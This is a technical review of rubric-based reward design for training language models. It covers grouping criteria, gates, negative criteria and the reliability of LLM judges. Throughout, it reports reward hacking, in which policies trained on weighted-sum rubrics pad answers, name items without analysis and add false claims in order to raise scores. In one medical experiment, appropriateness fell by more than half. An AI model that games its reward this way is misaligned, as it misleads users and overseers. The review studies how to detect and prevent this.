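The researchers first checked what each reward would encourage. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions, made specific edits to them, and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. "Grouped, same wording" puts the original criteria into ProRubric's groups without rewriting them or adding failure clauses.

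| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric | Whole-rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Adds an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Leaves out the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrases the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The paraphrases show that score changes of about one point are not meaningful. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raises the score by 7.3 points and leaving out the key advice lowers it by 0.9, so an answer that does both still scores higher. Grouping removes the gain from naming an item. Including the unnecessary test lowers the score substantially only under ProRubric or whole-rubric scoring, presumably because the original criteria don't forbid it.

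None of the rewards drops much when an answer leaves out the key advice. One likely reason is that the untrained model's answers already fail many of the groups, and a failed group has no points left to lose.

### What happened in training

In the main medical experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, three times with each reward, using prompts from RubricHub, a collection of model-written rubrics. They then scored the trained models on HealthBench in two ways. The usual HealthBench score is based on the physicians' criteria for each prompt. The other score, which they call appropriateness, uses a smaller set of criteria on which physicians had reached a consensus, such as whether a response states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge for both.

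| Training reward | Appropriateness | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole-rubric score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
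| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the weighted sum raised the HealthBench score by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. Judged by the HealthBench score alone, the training would have looked successful. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had earlier reported a similar reversal, in which judges without a rubric preferred the model from before training.

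ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 lost points and also scored higher on HealthBench than the weighted sum. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness was 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the weighted sum. The policy still ended well below the untrained model at both sizes, partly because the untrained model gives short, cautious answers, which do well on appropriateness but fail most of the prompt-specific criteria.

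One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the prompt. ProRubric's policy replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

### Was the weighted sum really to blame?

Shorter answers can't explain much of ProRubric's advantage. Its answers average 9,800 characters, compared with about 3,000 for the untrained model and 11,700 for the policy trained on the weighted sum. Halving that policy's response limit during training made its answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points.

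Another possibility is that training moved the policy too far from the original model. Developers often limit this with a KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy's word probabilities drift from the original model's. With the weighted sum, a strong penalty (a coefficient of 0.04) brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but the HealthBench score fell to 28.4, so the policy had learned little. With a weaker penalty (0.01), the weighted sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on HealthBench, while ProRubric scored 48.0 and 30.5. The penalty therefore worked much better when combined with grouping.

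Changing the weights did not help either. The researchers tripled the weight of the 13.5% of criteria tagged as critical, set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave negative weights to criteria that called for needless tests. If the original weights were roughly equal, this gave the critical criteria nearly 40% of the positive points. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. A long, padded answer can earn the larger reward for including the critical advice and still earn points for the padding.

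Adding a single generic criterion to every rubric did improve the weighted sum. The criterion required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The researchers gave it the same weight as an average ProRubric group, or between a fifth and a half of the rubric's original total. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, from 36.7 to 44.1 under whole-rubric scoring, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The comparison overstates the criterion's benefit, because the criterion requires almost the same thing as the consensus criteria. Still, it shows that a heavily weighted criterion can work if it penalizes the padding itself.

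The data can be ruled out with more confidence. Fine-tuning the same model on RubricHub's sample responses, each the highest-scoring of six, gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and a HealthBench score of 35.1. This appropriateness was higher than with any reward in the table, and fine-tuning used the rubrics only to select examples. However, it lowered accuracy on MedQA, a test with medical exam questions, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it unchanged.

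Strict gating was not essential, since partial credit for each group did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. Whole-rubric scoring, which uses no groups, also matched ProRubric. In all the successful rewards, the judge considers related criteria together instead of scoring each one separately. This fits the earlier finding of Gunjal and colleagues that whole-rubric scoring beats a weighted sum. Whole-rubric scoring is also the simpler remedy for a developer who doesn't need a verdict on each criterion.

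The size of the effect depends on the judge. Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge, scored appropriateness at 78.0 before training, 69.8 after training on the weighted sum and 75.9 after ProRubric. GPT-5.6-luna's scores were 33.7, 14.4 and 20.3. All three judges rank the policies in the same order, but training on the weighted sum lowered the score by about a tenth under Doubao-lite and by more than half under GPT-5.6-luna. No clinicians graded the trained policies' answers.

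### Where grouping helps less

To compare subjects, the researchers used four generic appropriateness criteria on 200 prompts per subject. The figures show the change from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Training on the weighted sum did not damage writing, and the researchers could not explain why. In science, whole-rubric scoring and grouping the criteria without rewriting them each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The researchers suggest that science criteria often demand a derivation, and that a judge struggles to check several derivations at once unless a model has first combined them into a coherent description. But the science rubrics average 7.5 criteria and include negative weights,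 while the others have about 30 criteria with positive weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

ProRubric did worse than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, which tests answers to scholarly questions, by 1.8 points with the smaller model and 0.9 with the larger one. Its policy tended to summarise the main methods in a field and omit some of the rare ones. A user who asks for an exhaustive list wants each additional item, so rewarding each item separately is appropriate there. Across seven benchmarks, ProRubric led by an average of 1.3 points with the smaller model (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.4).

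### Required, bonus and penalty terms

The required, bonus and penalty criteria of Mehta and colleagues separate must-haves from nice-to-haves in a different way. Their reward has one term for each type:

r = (share of required criteria met) + α × (share of bonus criteria met) − β × (share of penalty criteria violated)

The constants α and β, which are zero or positive, set how much bonuses and penalties count.

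The formula has no gate, so bonuses can still make up for a missing must-have. Suppose a walking tour is graded on four required criteria. Missing one lowers the score by 0.25, and meeting every bonus criterion adds α. A tour that meets three required criteria and all the bonuses scores 0.95 if α is 0.2 and 1.05 if α is 0.3. A tour that meets only the four required criteria scores 1, so it ranks higher in the first case and lower in the second. To keep bonuses from outweighing a must-have, α has to be smaller than 1 divided by the number of required criteria. With 19 required criteria, the median per prompt in their data, α has to be below about 0.05.

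Under GRPO, the three types also differ less than one would expect from their names. The algorithm compares each response with the average for the same prompt, so a response that omits a bonus scores lower relative to those that include it. Deducting β for a fault has the same effect as awarding β for avoiding it, because the two rewards differ only by a constant, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average. The formula then works like an ordinary weighted sum with three sizes of weight.

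α and β were both zero in the instruction-following run, so we still don't know how well the extra terms work. Mehta and colleagues list a broader study of such asymmetric rewards as an open question.

### Vetoes over the whole score

A stronger gate reduces the whole score to zero if a response fails a single criterion. KWBench, a benchmark by Maloo, applies this gate to its five mandatory criteria. A response that meets all five receives a score of 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i, where g and i are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria it meets.

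The best of the 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of the tasks. Models that scored zero on a task still met about half of its other criteria. If missing a mandatory criterion did not reduce the score to zero, a response that met four of the five mandatory criteria and half of the rest would score 0.62, more than a response that met all five and nothing else.

Maloo justifies the gate with a task about an engineer who drives colleagues away and has sued a previous employer. The response has to be a performance improvement plan, a formal document that may later serve as evidence in court. If one goal depends on colleagues' cooperation or opinions, the engineer has grounds to challenge the whole plan, even if four other goals are sound. In such cases a weighted average would overstate the response's quality.

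In several training methods, failing one criterion can cancel the credit earned on others. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary rubric score by the verdicts on a separate set of criteria against reward hacking, so violating any one of them reduces the reward to zero. It cites Huang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) as an earlier method with such a veto. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, merits earn weighted partial credit, but a confirmed pitfall cancels that credit and the credit for the final answer.

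*Chaining the Evidence* (2026), on training search agents, gives an attempt rubric credit only if its final answer is correct. When attempts with wrong answers could also earn this credit, some received positive advantages, which trained the policy to produce well-supported wrong answers. This happened particularly early in training, when a group often contained few correct answers.

A veto can apply to only part of the score. Loye and colleagues mark some criteria as non-negotiable, and breaking one gives a penalty score to that criterion's dimension without changing the scores for the other three.

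### What a gate costs

Strict gates can leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Suppose a policy meets each of 20 required criteria with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It then meets all 20 in about 1.2% of its responses. If the reward is all-or-nothing and the policy samples 16 responses to a prompt, all 16 score zero about 83% of the time, and the prompt then has no effect on training. If the criteria were split into sets of four, the policy would pass each set 41% of the time.

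This happened in the experiment with a single ProRubric group. In about two-thirds of the sampled groups of responses, every response received the same reward, and the HealthBench score was 1.5 points lower than with several ProRubric groups. Strong models would face the same problem with long rubrics. In a June 2026 comparison by Mehta and colleagues, the best of 18 models met every criterion on 40.4% of the tasks, and two models did so on none.

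All-or-nothing rewards can still work. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compares three rewards for training on instruction following. The model scored 58.1 when rewarded only for meeting every criterion, 53.6 when rewarded for the share of criteria it met, and 55.7 with an equal mix of the two. Benchmarks for instruction following often count a response as successful only if it obeys every instruction, so the all-or-nothing reward was also the closest to how such benchmarks score responses. It can only have worked because the model met every criterion often enough for the groups of responses to contain both successes and failures.

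The judge's mistakes also affect the score more when criteria are grouped. In the weighted sum for the bicarbonate rubric, one wrong verdict changes the score by at most 0.19. With the dose items grouped, wrongly rejecting any one of the four lowers a perfect response's score from 1.00 to 0.32. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that a response meets, a perfect response passes a group of four 81% of the time and a group of 20 only 36%. Strict instructions to the judge add to the risk. For example, *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) has the judge answer no to a criterion if the response contains even a minor inaccuracy on that point.

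For this reason, some systems base their gates on checks that a program can run. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out banking tasks, failing a mandatory criterion sets the reward to zero. All 25 of its criteria on required actions are mandatory, and a program checks whether the agent took those actions. An agent that fails the check fails the criterion, but passing does not guarantee that the agent meets it. Loye and colleagues also use programs to check every criterion except whether a response is a refusal.

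A program can't tell whether a criterion should be mandatory. Whoever assigns the labels still has to decide, and the TREC assessors often disagreed about which facts were vital.

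## Should a rubric list faults as well as merits?

Gates and vetoes only protect criteria already in the rubric. If no criterion mentions a fault, a response can contain it without losing points. Faults are also harder to list than merits. The bicarbonate rubric states the right dose in one line, but a full list of faults would have to include every dangerous dose, invented guideline and irrelevant paragraph. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* argues more generally that a rubric writer can list the facts, disclaimers and formatting a response should contain, but not all the ways it could be misleading, bloated, overconfident or subtly false.

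Leaving faults out of a rubric matters most in training. Suppose an extra sentence has a 20% chance of meeting a criterion worth 0.05 of the score and a 30% chance of being false. Adding it raises the expected score by 0.01 if the rubric has no penalty for false statements, but lowers it by 0.005 if the rubric deducts 0.05 for a false statement. When a rubric lists only merits, extra content can raise the score but not lower it, so training favours longer responses even if the additions are wrong more often than they are useful.

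### A policy trained mostly on merits

For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts with model-written rubrics from RubricHub, using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every criterion had a positive weight, so even prohibitions were worded as merits, such as "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria". GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded responses from before and after training. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of criteria met.

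| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Change in share met |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | +12.5 |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | +18.1 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | +5.7 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | +34.9 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | +23.4 |
| All presence-based | 90.2% | +14.9 |
| Leaves out forbidden content | 5.0% | −6.3 |
| Is verifiably correct | 3.6% | +2.9 |
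| All absence-based | 8.6% | −2.0 |

The same three judges also compared the trained policy's responses with the untrained model's. They preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't.

The judges without the rubric also rated several qualities from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. Safety fell by 0.15, although safety disclaimers had improved more than any other kind of criterion.

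The instructions to these judges may have exaggerated the decline. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate response. Without that guidance, they might have given completeness more credit. The instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they direct the judges to the faults that the rubrics rarely penalized.

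### Did the missing faults cause the decline?

The evidence is correlational. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The researchers compared responses to the same prompt at different stages of training and found that those meeting more presence-based criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). Meeting more absence-based criteria had no such link with length. The share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many presence-based criteria a response met (−0.01), which suggests that the policy made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

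The study didn't test the explanation directly by training a second policy on rubrics that list more faults. The researchers suggest targeted negative criteria as a next step. They also ran each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

A comparison with HealthBench doesn't settle the question. Absence-based criteria hold 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench, and the policy's overall rating on HealthBench prompts fell by only 0.24. But the better balance of HealthBench's criteria can't explain the smaller decline, because the policy had trained on RubricHub's rubrics instead.

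The imbalance seems to be only part of the cause. In the grouping experiments described earlier, which also used RubricHub, grouping the existing criteria reduced the damage without adding any faults to the rubrics.

### An audit of failed rewards

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines individual failures instead of averages. In the paper's system, a model writes both the tasks and the rubrics. A rubric usually starts with two to four merits, and the system is set to add a fault to the rubric for about three-quarters of the tasks.

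During training, the policy wrote several answers to each task, and a model that couldn't see the rubric ranked them. Dai and colleagues recorded a case whenever the answer with the highest rubric score was not among the best in this blind ranking and one of the best had scored at least 0.15 lower on the rubric. GPT-5.5 examined both answers in each of the 12,147 cases and chose one explanation for the disagreement. The columns show runs aimed at HealthBench Professional (525 tasks written by physicians), PRBench and ProfBench.

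| Explanation | HealthBench Professional | PRBench | ProfBench | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalizes | 33% | 39% | 22% | 33% |
| Ambiguous criterion | 35% | 21% | 21% | 29% |
| No failure: the blind ranking was wrong | 12% | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| Criterion itself wrong, outdated or arbitrary | 9% | 14% | 32% | 14% |
| Criterion rewards citations that the judge can't verify | 10% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
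| Missing merit | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Unpenalized content was the largest category overall. In one market-entry report, the answer treated the whole potential market as the firm's own revenue and recommended immediate entry. It scored 0.68 while the better answer scored 0.32, because the three criteria checked only the market-size arithmetic. In a medical coding task, an answer gave the cause of an injury as the main diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. It met all four criteria because the rubric only required the code to appear somewhere.

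The ranking of the categories is uncertain because the auditor considered them in a fixed order and chose the first that applied. It considered unpenalized content before ambiguous criteria, and missing merits last. In about two-thirds of the cases in the two largest categories, its second choice was the other of the two. With a different order, ambiguous criteria could have been the largest category, and missing merits could have been more common. The audit is still good evidence that errors not covered by the rubric are common, especially since many of these rubrics already listed at least one fault.

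### What the added criteria achieved

Dai and colleagues used some of these cases to repair the rubrics. A model proposed new criteria, and the judge tested each one on both answers. A negative criterion stayed only if the overrated answer alone committed the fault, and a positive criterion stayed only if the better answer alone met it.

One task concerned an 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. The overrated answer gave the patient one point instead of two for age on a stroke-risk scale. It also recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner, although the patient's weight and kidney function, which determine whether a lower dose is justified, were unknown. The original rubric penalized neither error. After criteria on the risk score and the dose were added, the reward for the policy's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

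In the run with a 9-billion-parameter policy, only 276 of the 1,451 new criteria the system accepted were negative. The overrated answer led by 0.40 on average when the system found the case, and each accepted criterion reduced the lead by 0.23 on average. Adding the adversarial tests and repairs raised the final score on HealthBench Professional from 50.6% to 53.3%. Both results combine the effects of positive and negative criteria, so the contribution of the negative ones is unknown.

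Most of the repairs were merits, even though missing merits explained only 1% of the failures. One reason is that a merit can often counter a wrong statement by requiring the right one. If a criterion demands two points for age, an answer that gives one point loses credit without a separate penalty. The instructions also told the repair model to prefer at least one merit where possible, on the grounds that a merit requires the missing knowledge while a fault forbids only one way of avoiding it. The large share of merits is therefore partly a product of the instructions, not independent evidence that merits work better.

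### Two ways to score a fault

A rubric can subtract points when a response commits a fault, or award points when it avoids one. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts points. It is a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions with expert-written criteria. In one question, the user received repeated money transfers from an admirer, who now claims the money was a loan and is suing for repayment. The table applies five published criteria to an invented response that assesses the case fairly well but gives harmful tactical advice.

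| Criterion | Points | Does the description fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Concludes that the claim is unlikely to succeed in full | +6 | Yes |
| Cites the rule on private lending and explains that transfers alone don't prove a loan | +7 | No |
| Identifies at least three points in the user's favour | +6 | Yes |
| Accepts without question that the parties agreed on a loan | −8 | No |
| Advises admitting the loan in exchange for less interest or payment in instalments | −6 | Yes |

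The response earns 12 of the 19 positive points and loses 6 for the advice. LEXRUBRIC divides by the positive points only, so the score is 6 / 19, or 0.32. The other convention gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of all the points, ignoring their signs. The response then earns 12 points for its merits and 8 for questioning the loan, so the score is 20 / 33, or 0.61.

| Response | Subtracting for faults | Crediting avoidance |
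|---|---|---|
| The response above | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| The same response without the harmful advice | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| A response that only recommends seeing a lawyer | 0.00 | 0.42 |

Both conventions rank the three responses in the same order. If P is the total of the positive points, N the total of the negative points without their signs, and s the score under subtraction, the score under the other convention is (Ps + N) / (P + N). This formula scales and shifts all the scores for a prompt in the same way. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, the scaling and the shift cancel, so training is almost the same under either convention.

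The choice matters when the algorithm leaves out that division, as in the version of GRPO that Dai and colleagues used, which only subtracts the group's average. There, the harmful advice would lower the response's standing by 0.32 under subtraction but by only 0.18 under the other convention. The choice also matters if a program clips negative scores to zero, because a response with one serious fault may then tie with a response with five.

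Scores can differ a great deal depending on whether a rubric subtracts points for faults or gives credit for avoiding them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the trained policy improved from 21.2% to 30.8% on HealthBench under subtraction, while the same responses showed an improvement from 47.4% to 53.9% when avoiding faults earned credit. Scores under the two conventions therefore can't be compared. Subtraction can also produce a negative average, as it did for the weakest model on LEXRUBRIC's hardest consultation questions.

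### Is a fault "met" when the response is good?

Negative criteria can confuse a judge, because "met" usually means the response did something right. On the criterion about admitting the loan, the response with the harmful advice should be marked "met", and the otherwise identical response without it "not met". If the judge instead marks whether each response is good, it reverses both verdicts. The harmful response then scores 0.63 and the better one 0.32, so training would teach the policy to give the advice.

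Grading prompts include instructions and examples to prevent this. The prompt in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tells the judge to report whether the criterion is met, not whether the response is good. In one of its examples, a response correctly explains the seasons and the criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information", so the right verdict is "false". *LEXRUBRIC* has a similar legal example, in which the response gives sound advice on a dismissal and the criterion describes clearly wrong or misleading information.

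Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use a separate prompt for pitfalls, which they define as mistakes or omissions that a good response should avoid. The judge answers only whether the pitfall is present, and the word "met" is not used. A program then converts "present" to 0 and "not present" to 1, so the judge doesn't have to decide how the verdict should affect the score.

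Clear instructions to the judge can't fully make up for inconsistent criteria. Gunjal and colleagues state in a footnote that pitfalls are phrased positively, so that meeting them adds to the score, but their instructions for writing medical rubrics require every pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The bicarbonate item follows this rule, so a response that leaves out the risks of overcorrection meets its literal wording.

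The published example from RaR-Science, on the solubility of boric acid, is worded the opposite way. Its pitfall is that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" that a constant for ionic compounds determines the result, so a response meets the criterion by avoiding the mistake. Both pitfalls have a weight of −1 in the published data. Read literally, that weight correctly penalizes the omission in the bicarbonate response, but it also penalizes a chemistry response for avoiding the mistake. A positive weight would correct the chemistry item but reward the omission in the medical one. Anyone who reuses the data has to check the wording of each pitfall, or use a prompt such as that of Yazdani and colleagues, which has the grader check whether the response made the mistake.

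Dai and colleagues prevent the problem when the criteria are written. Their system automatically rejects negative criteria that begin with phrases such as "Does not", "Avoids" or "Fails to", because judges mark them as met when the answer is correct. An acceptable version names the mistake, as in "Recommends continuing metformin at an eGFR of 25", which means keeping a patient with very poor kidney function on a diabetes drug. This rule would reject the opening "Does not mention" that Gunjal and colleagues require. An omission is usually simplest to handle as a merit with a positive weight, such as "Warns about the risks of rapid overcorrection".

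### The case against negative criteria

Even a clearly worded fault may contribute little if it is generic, which may be why removing the pitfalls made no difference in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. "Contains misinformation" applies to any prompt, but the judge still has to find the misinformation. The negative criteria in LEXRUBRIC are more useful because they name tempting mistakes that lawyers identified in particular disputes. For example, in a question about a courier who delivers a package to the wrong person, one criterion deducts 5 points if the answer says the recipient committed fraud by later refusing to return the contents.

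Criteria that name specific faults have the opposite weakness, since they catch only the errors that the rubric's author expected. Dai and colleagues found that after a rubric's first repair, an adversary that had already beaten it found a new way to do so in 247 of 293 cases. Longer lists would presumably help, but a policy produces new kinds of errors as it changes during training.

Faults also do little to separate a good response from an evasive one, so a rubric made mostly of faults would teach a policy to say as little as possible. In the legal example, the response that only recommends seeing a lawyer avoids both faults and earns 0.42 under the convention that credits avoidance. Subtracting the same amount from every score would leave the ranking unchanged, so the protection against evasive responses comes from merits that an empty response can't meet.

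### Checking the whole answer

Dai and colleagues recommend adding a correctness check on the whole answer to the list of criteria, because it doesn't require the rubric's author to predict each error. Some rubrics already contain such a check, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions". But correctness criteria made up only 3.6% of the weight in the RubricHub sample, so a policy that fails them can easily make up the lost points with extra content.

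Giving a generic criterion heavy weight seems to have helped in the grouping experiments. That criterion tested relevance more than truth, so a correctness check might not work as well. The same experiments also used failure clauses to void a group of criteria, which applies a similar idea to one part of an answer at a time.

A yes/no check is also crude, because a response with one minor error fails just like a response with ten serious ones. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* extracts the factual claims from each response and counts the false ones, which would give a finer signal. The paper uses this count for analysis, not as a reward, and computing it for every response in training would add work to the grading.

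An overall judgement can't simply replace the criteria, because a judge that compares whole answers without a rubric makes mistakes too. In the audit, 17% of the supposed reward failures were errors in the blind ranking. The judge tended to favour longer or tidier answers, despite instructions to ignore length and formatting, and it couldn't verify legal rules or arithmetic. A preference for length can't explain why judges without a rubric preferred the untrained medical model, whose responses were much shorter.

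Some faults can be measured without a judge. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, deducting 0.0147 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. At that rate, a response of 5,778 characters, the average for the trained medical policy, would lose 0.11, while one of 2,086 characters would lose almost nothing. Dai and colleagues applied the same deduction during training. The deduction penalizes extra length, which a list of merits does not, but it penalizes useful detail as much as padding.

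## How is reliability measured, and which criteria are graded reliably?

A criterion only works if the judge applies it consistently. This consistency is called reliability, while validity is whether the score measures the quality the rubric's author had in mind. Reliability involves four separate questions: whether a judge gives the same verdict when it grades the same response twice, whether different judges agree, whether judges agree with people, and whether people agree with each other. High consistency in one of these respects doesn't guarantee it in the others, so it matters which one a published figure measures.

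### Three statistics for the same verdicts

Suppose a judge and a physician each check the same 100 criteria.

| | Physician: met | Physician: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge: not met | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts that match, here (80 + 5) / 100, or 85%. A judge could reach the same 85% agreement with the physician by marking every criterion as met without reading the response.

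Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. The judge marks 90% of the criteria as met and the physician 85%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both choose "met" 76.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.85) and both choose "not met" 1.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.15), for a total of 78%. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by the most that the difference could be:

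κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge that marks everything as met gets 0.

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so the rare verdict counts as much as the common one. The F1 for a verdict is twice the number of times both graders gave it, divided by the sum of the times each grader gave it. Here F1 is 160 / 175, or 0.91, for "met" and 10 / 25, or 0.40, for "not met", so macro-F1 is 0.66.

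The three figures differ because the response meets most of the criteria, which leaves few failures to find. The judge found 5 of the 15 that the physician marked. If the physician had marked 50 of the 100 criteria as met, and the judge had again made 10 errors in one direction and 5 in the other, raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70 and macro-F1 0.85. Kappas from data sets with different shares of met criteria are therefore hard to compare.

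Rao and Callison-Burch found an extreme case when they tested their Autorubric framework on RiceChem, a set of 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions that teaching assistants had graded on 27 yes/no criteria. One criterion requires students to mention that elements combine to form compounds. The judge matched the human grade for this criterion on 93% of the test answers, but kappa was 0. Nearly every student had met the criterion, so always answering "met" would have matched the human grades as often.

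On graded scales, quadratic-weighted kappa penalizes an error of two levels four times as much as an error of one. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement among several judges. Rank correlations, such as Spearman's and Kendall's, compare only the order of the scores, so a judge that always scores one point too high can still get a perfect correlation of 1.

### Does a judge repeat itself?

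LLM judges grade well-written yes/no criteria very consistently. For *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for coding agents, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers about codebases five times each. All five verdicts matched on 99.2% of the items, and the average kappa between runs was 0.98. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, a much smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, graded ten mathematics solutions ten times each, and its repeated verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time.

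Even this small instability adds up if a response has to meet every criterion, as in SWE Atlas. If 0.8% of criteria get inconsistent verdicts, independently of each other, a rubric of ten criteria has about an 8% chance of containing at least one such criterion.

Graded scores are less stable. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges each graded the same items three times. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge gave different scores.

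| Judge | News summaries, scored 1 to 5 | Medical replies, yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.6% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 2.5% |

All five judges were more consistent on the yes/no task, partly because two options leave less room for disagreement than five. The tasks also differ in other ways. Haiku was almost perfectly consistent because it ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output every time, whether or not that output is correct.

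### Do different judges agree?

Raghavendra and colleagues also compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 1,306 verdicts. Kappa was between 0.74 and 0.84 for each pair of models. They attribute this agreement to the wording of the criteria, each of which tests one thing and needs no outside context. Three experts had reviewed every task, and the team had removed any criterion that at least two experts found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

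Agreement was lower on ResearcherBench's questions about AI research, where Rao and Callison-Burch used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to grade three commercial research systems. The judges agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. In 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Sonnet did not, so the disagreement came largely from Gemini being more lenient.

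Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but their rankings matched on only 15 of the 65 individual questions. The overall order may be enough for a benchmark, but agreement on individual questions matters more for training because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt with one another.

### Do judges agree with people?

The table shows results from four tests against human verdicts on yes/no criteria. A dash means that the researchers reported a different statistic.

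| Test | Task | Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Coding | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards* | Mathematics | GPT-OSS-20B | 89.3% | 0.76 | – |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Chemistry answers | Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 0.59 | – |
| Han and Kim | Medical replies | Majority of five judges | – | – | 0.68 |

The coding result is the best, but it comes from only 200 gradings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had kappas of 0.84 and 0.78 on the same sample. The mathematics result covers 664 criteria, but the annotators were two of the paper's authors, who may have interpreted the criteria in line with the instructions they had written for the judge. The mathematics kappa is far higher than the 0.32 in the first example, although raw agreement is only about four percentage points higher, because chance agreement, calculated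 from the two published figures, was about 55%, compared with 78% in the first example.

The medical replies come from HealthBench, and the human verdict on each is the majority view of the physicians who checked it. The macro-F1 of 0.68 is close to the 0.66 in the invented table, so the judges either missed many failures or reported many that the physicians didn't. Judges that score HealthBench replies may therefore be much less accurate than the coding figures suggest.

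### Do people agree among themselves?

People agree well on narrow questions. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026), two annotators judged whether cited passages supported each of 100 claims. They agreed on 94, with a kappa of 0.81.

Agreement is much lower for broad qualities on graded scales. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared each human rater's scores with the average of the other raters' scores on six data sets of essays, dialogues and long answers. Quadratic-weighted kappa ranged from 0.29 to 0.52. The raters were given the criteria, so their disagreement is separate from experts' disagreement over what a rubric should include.

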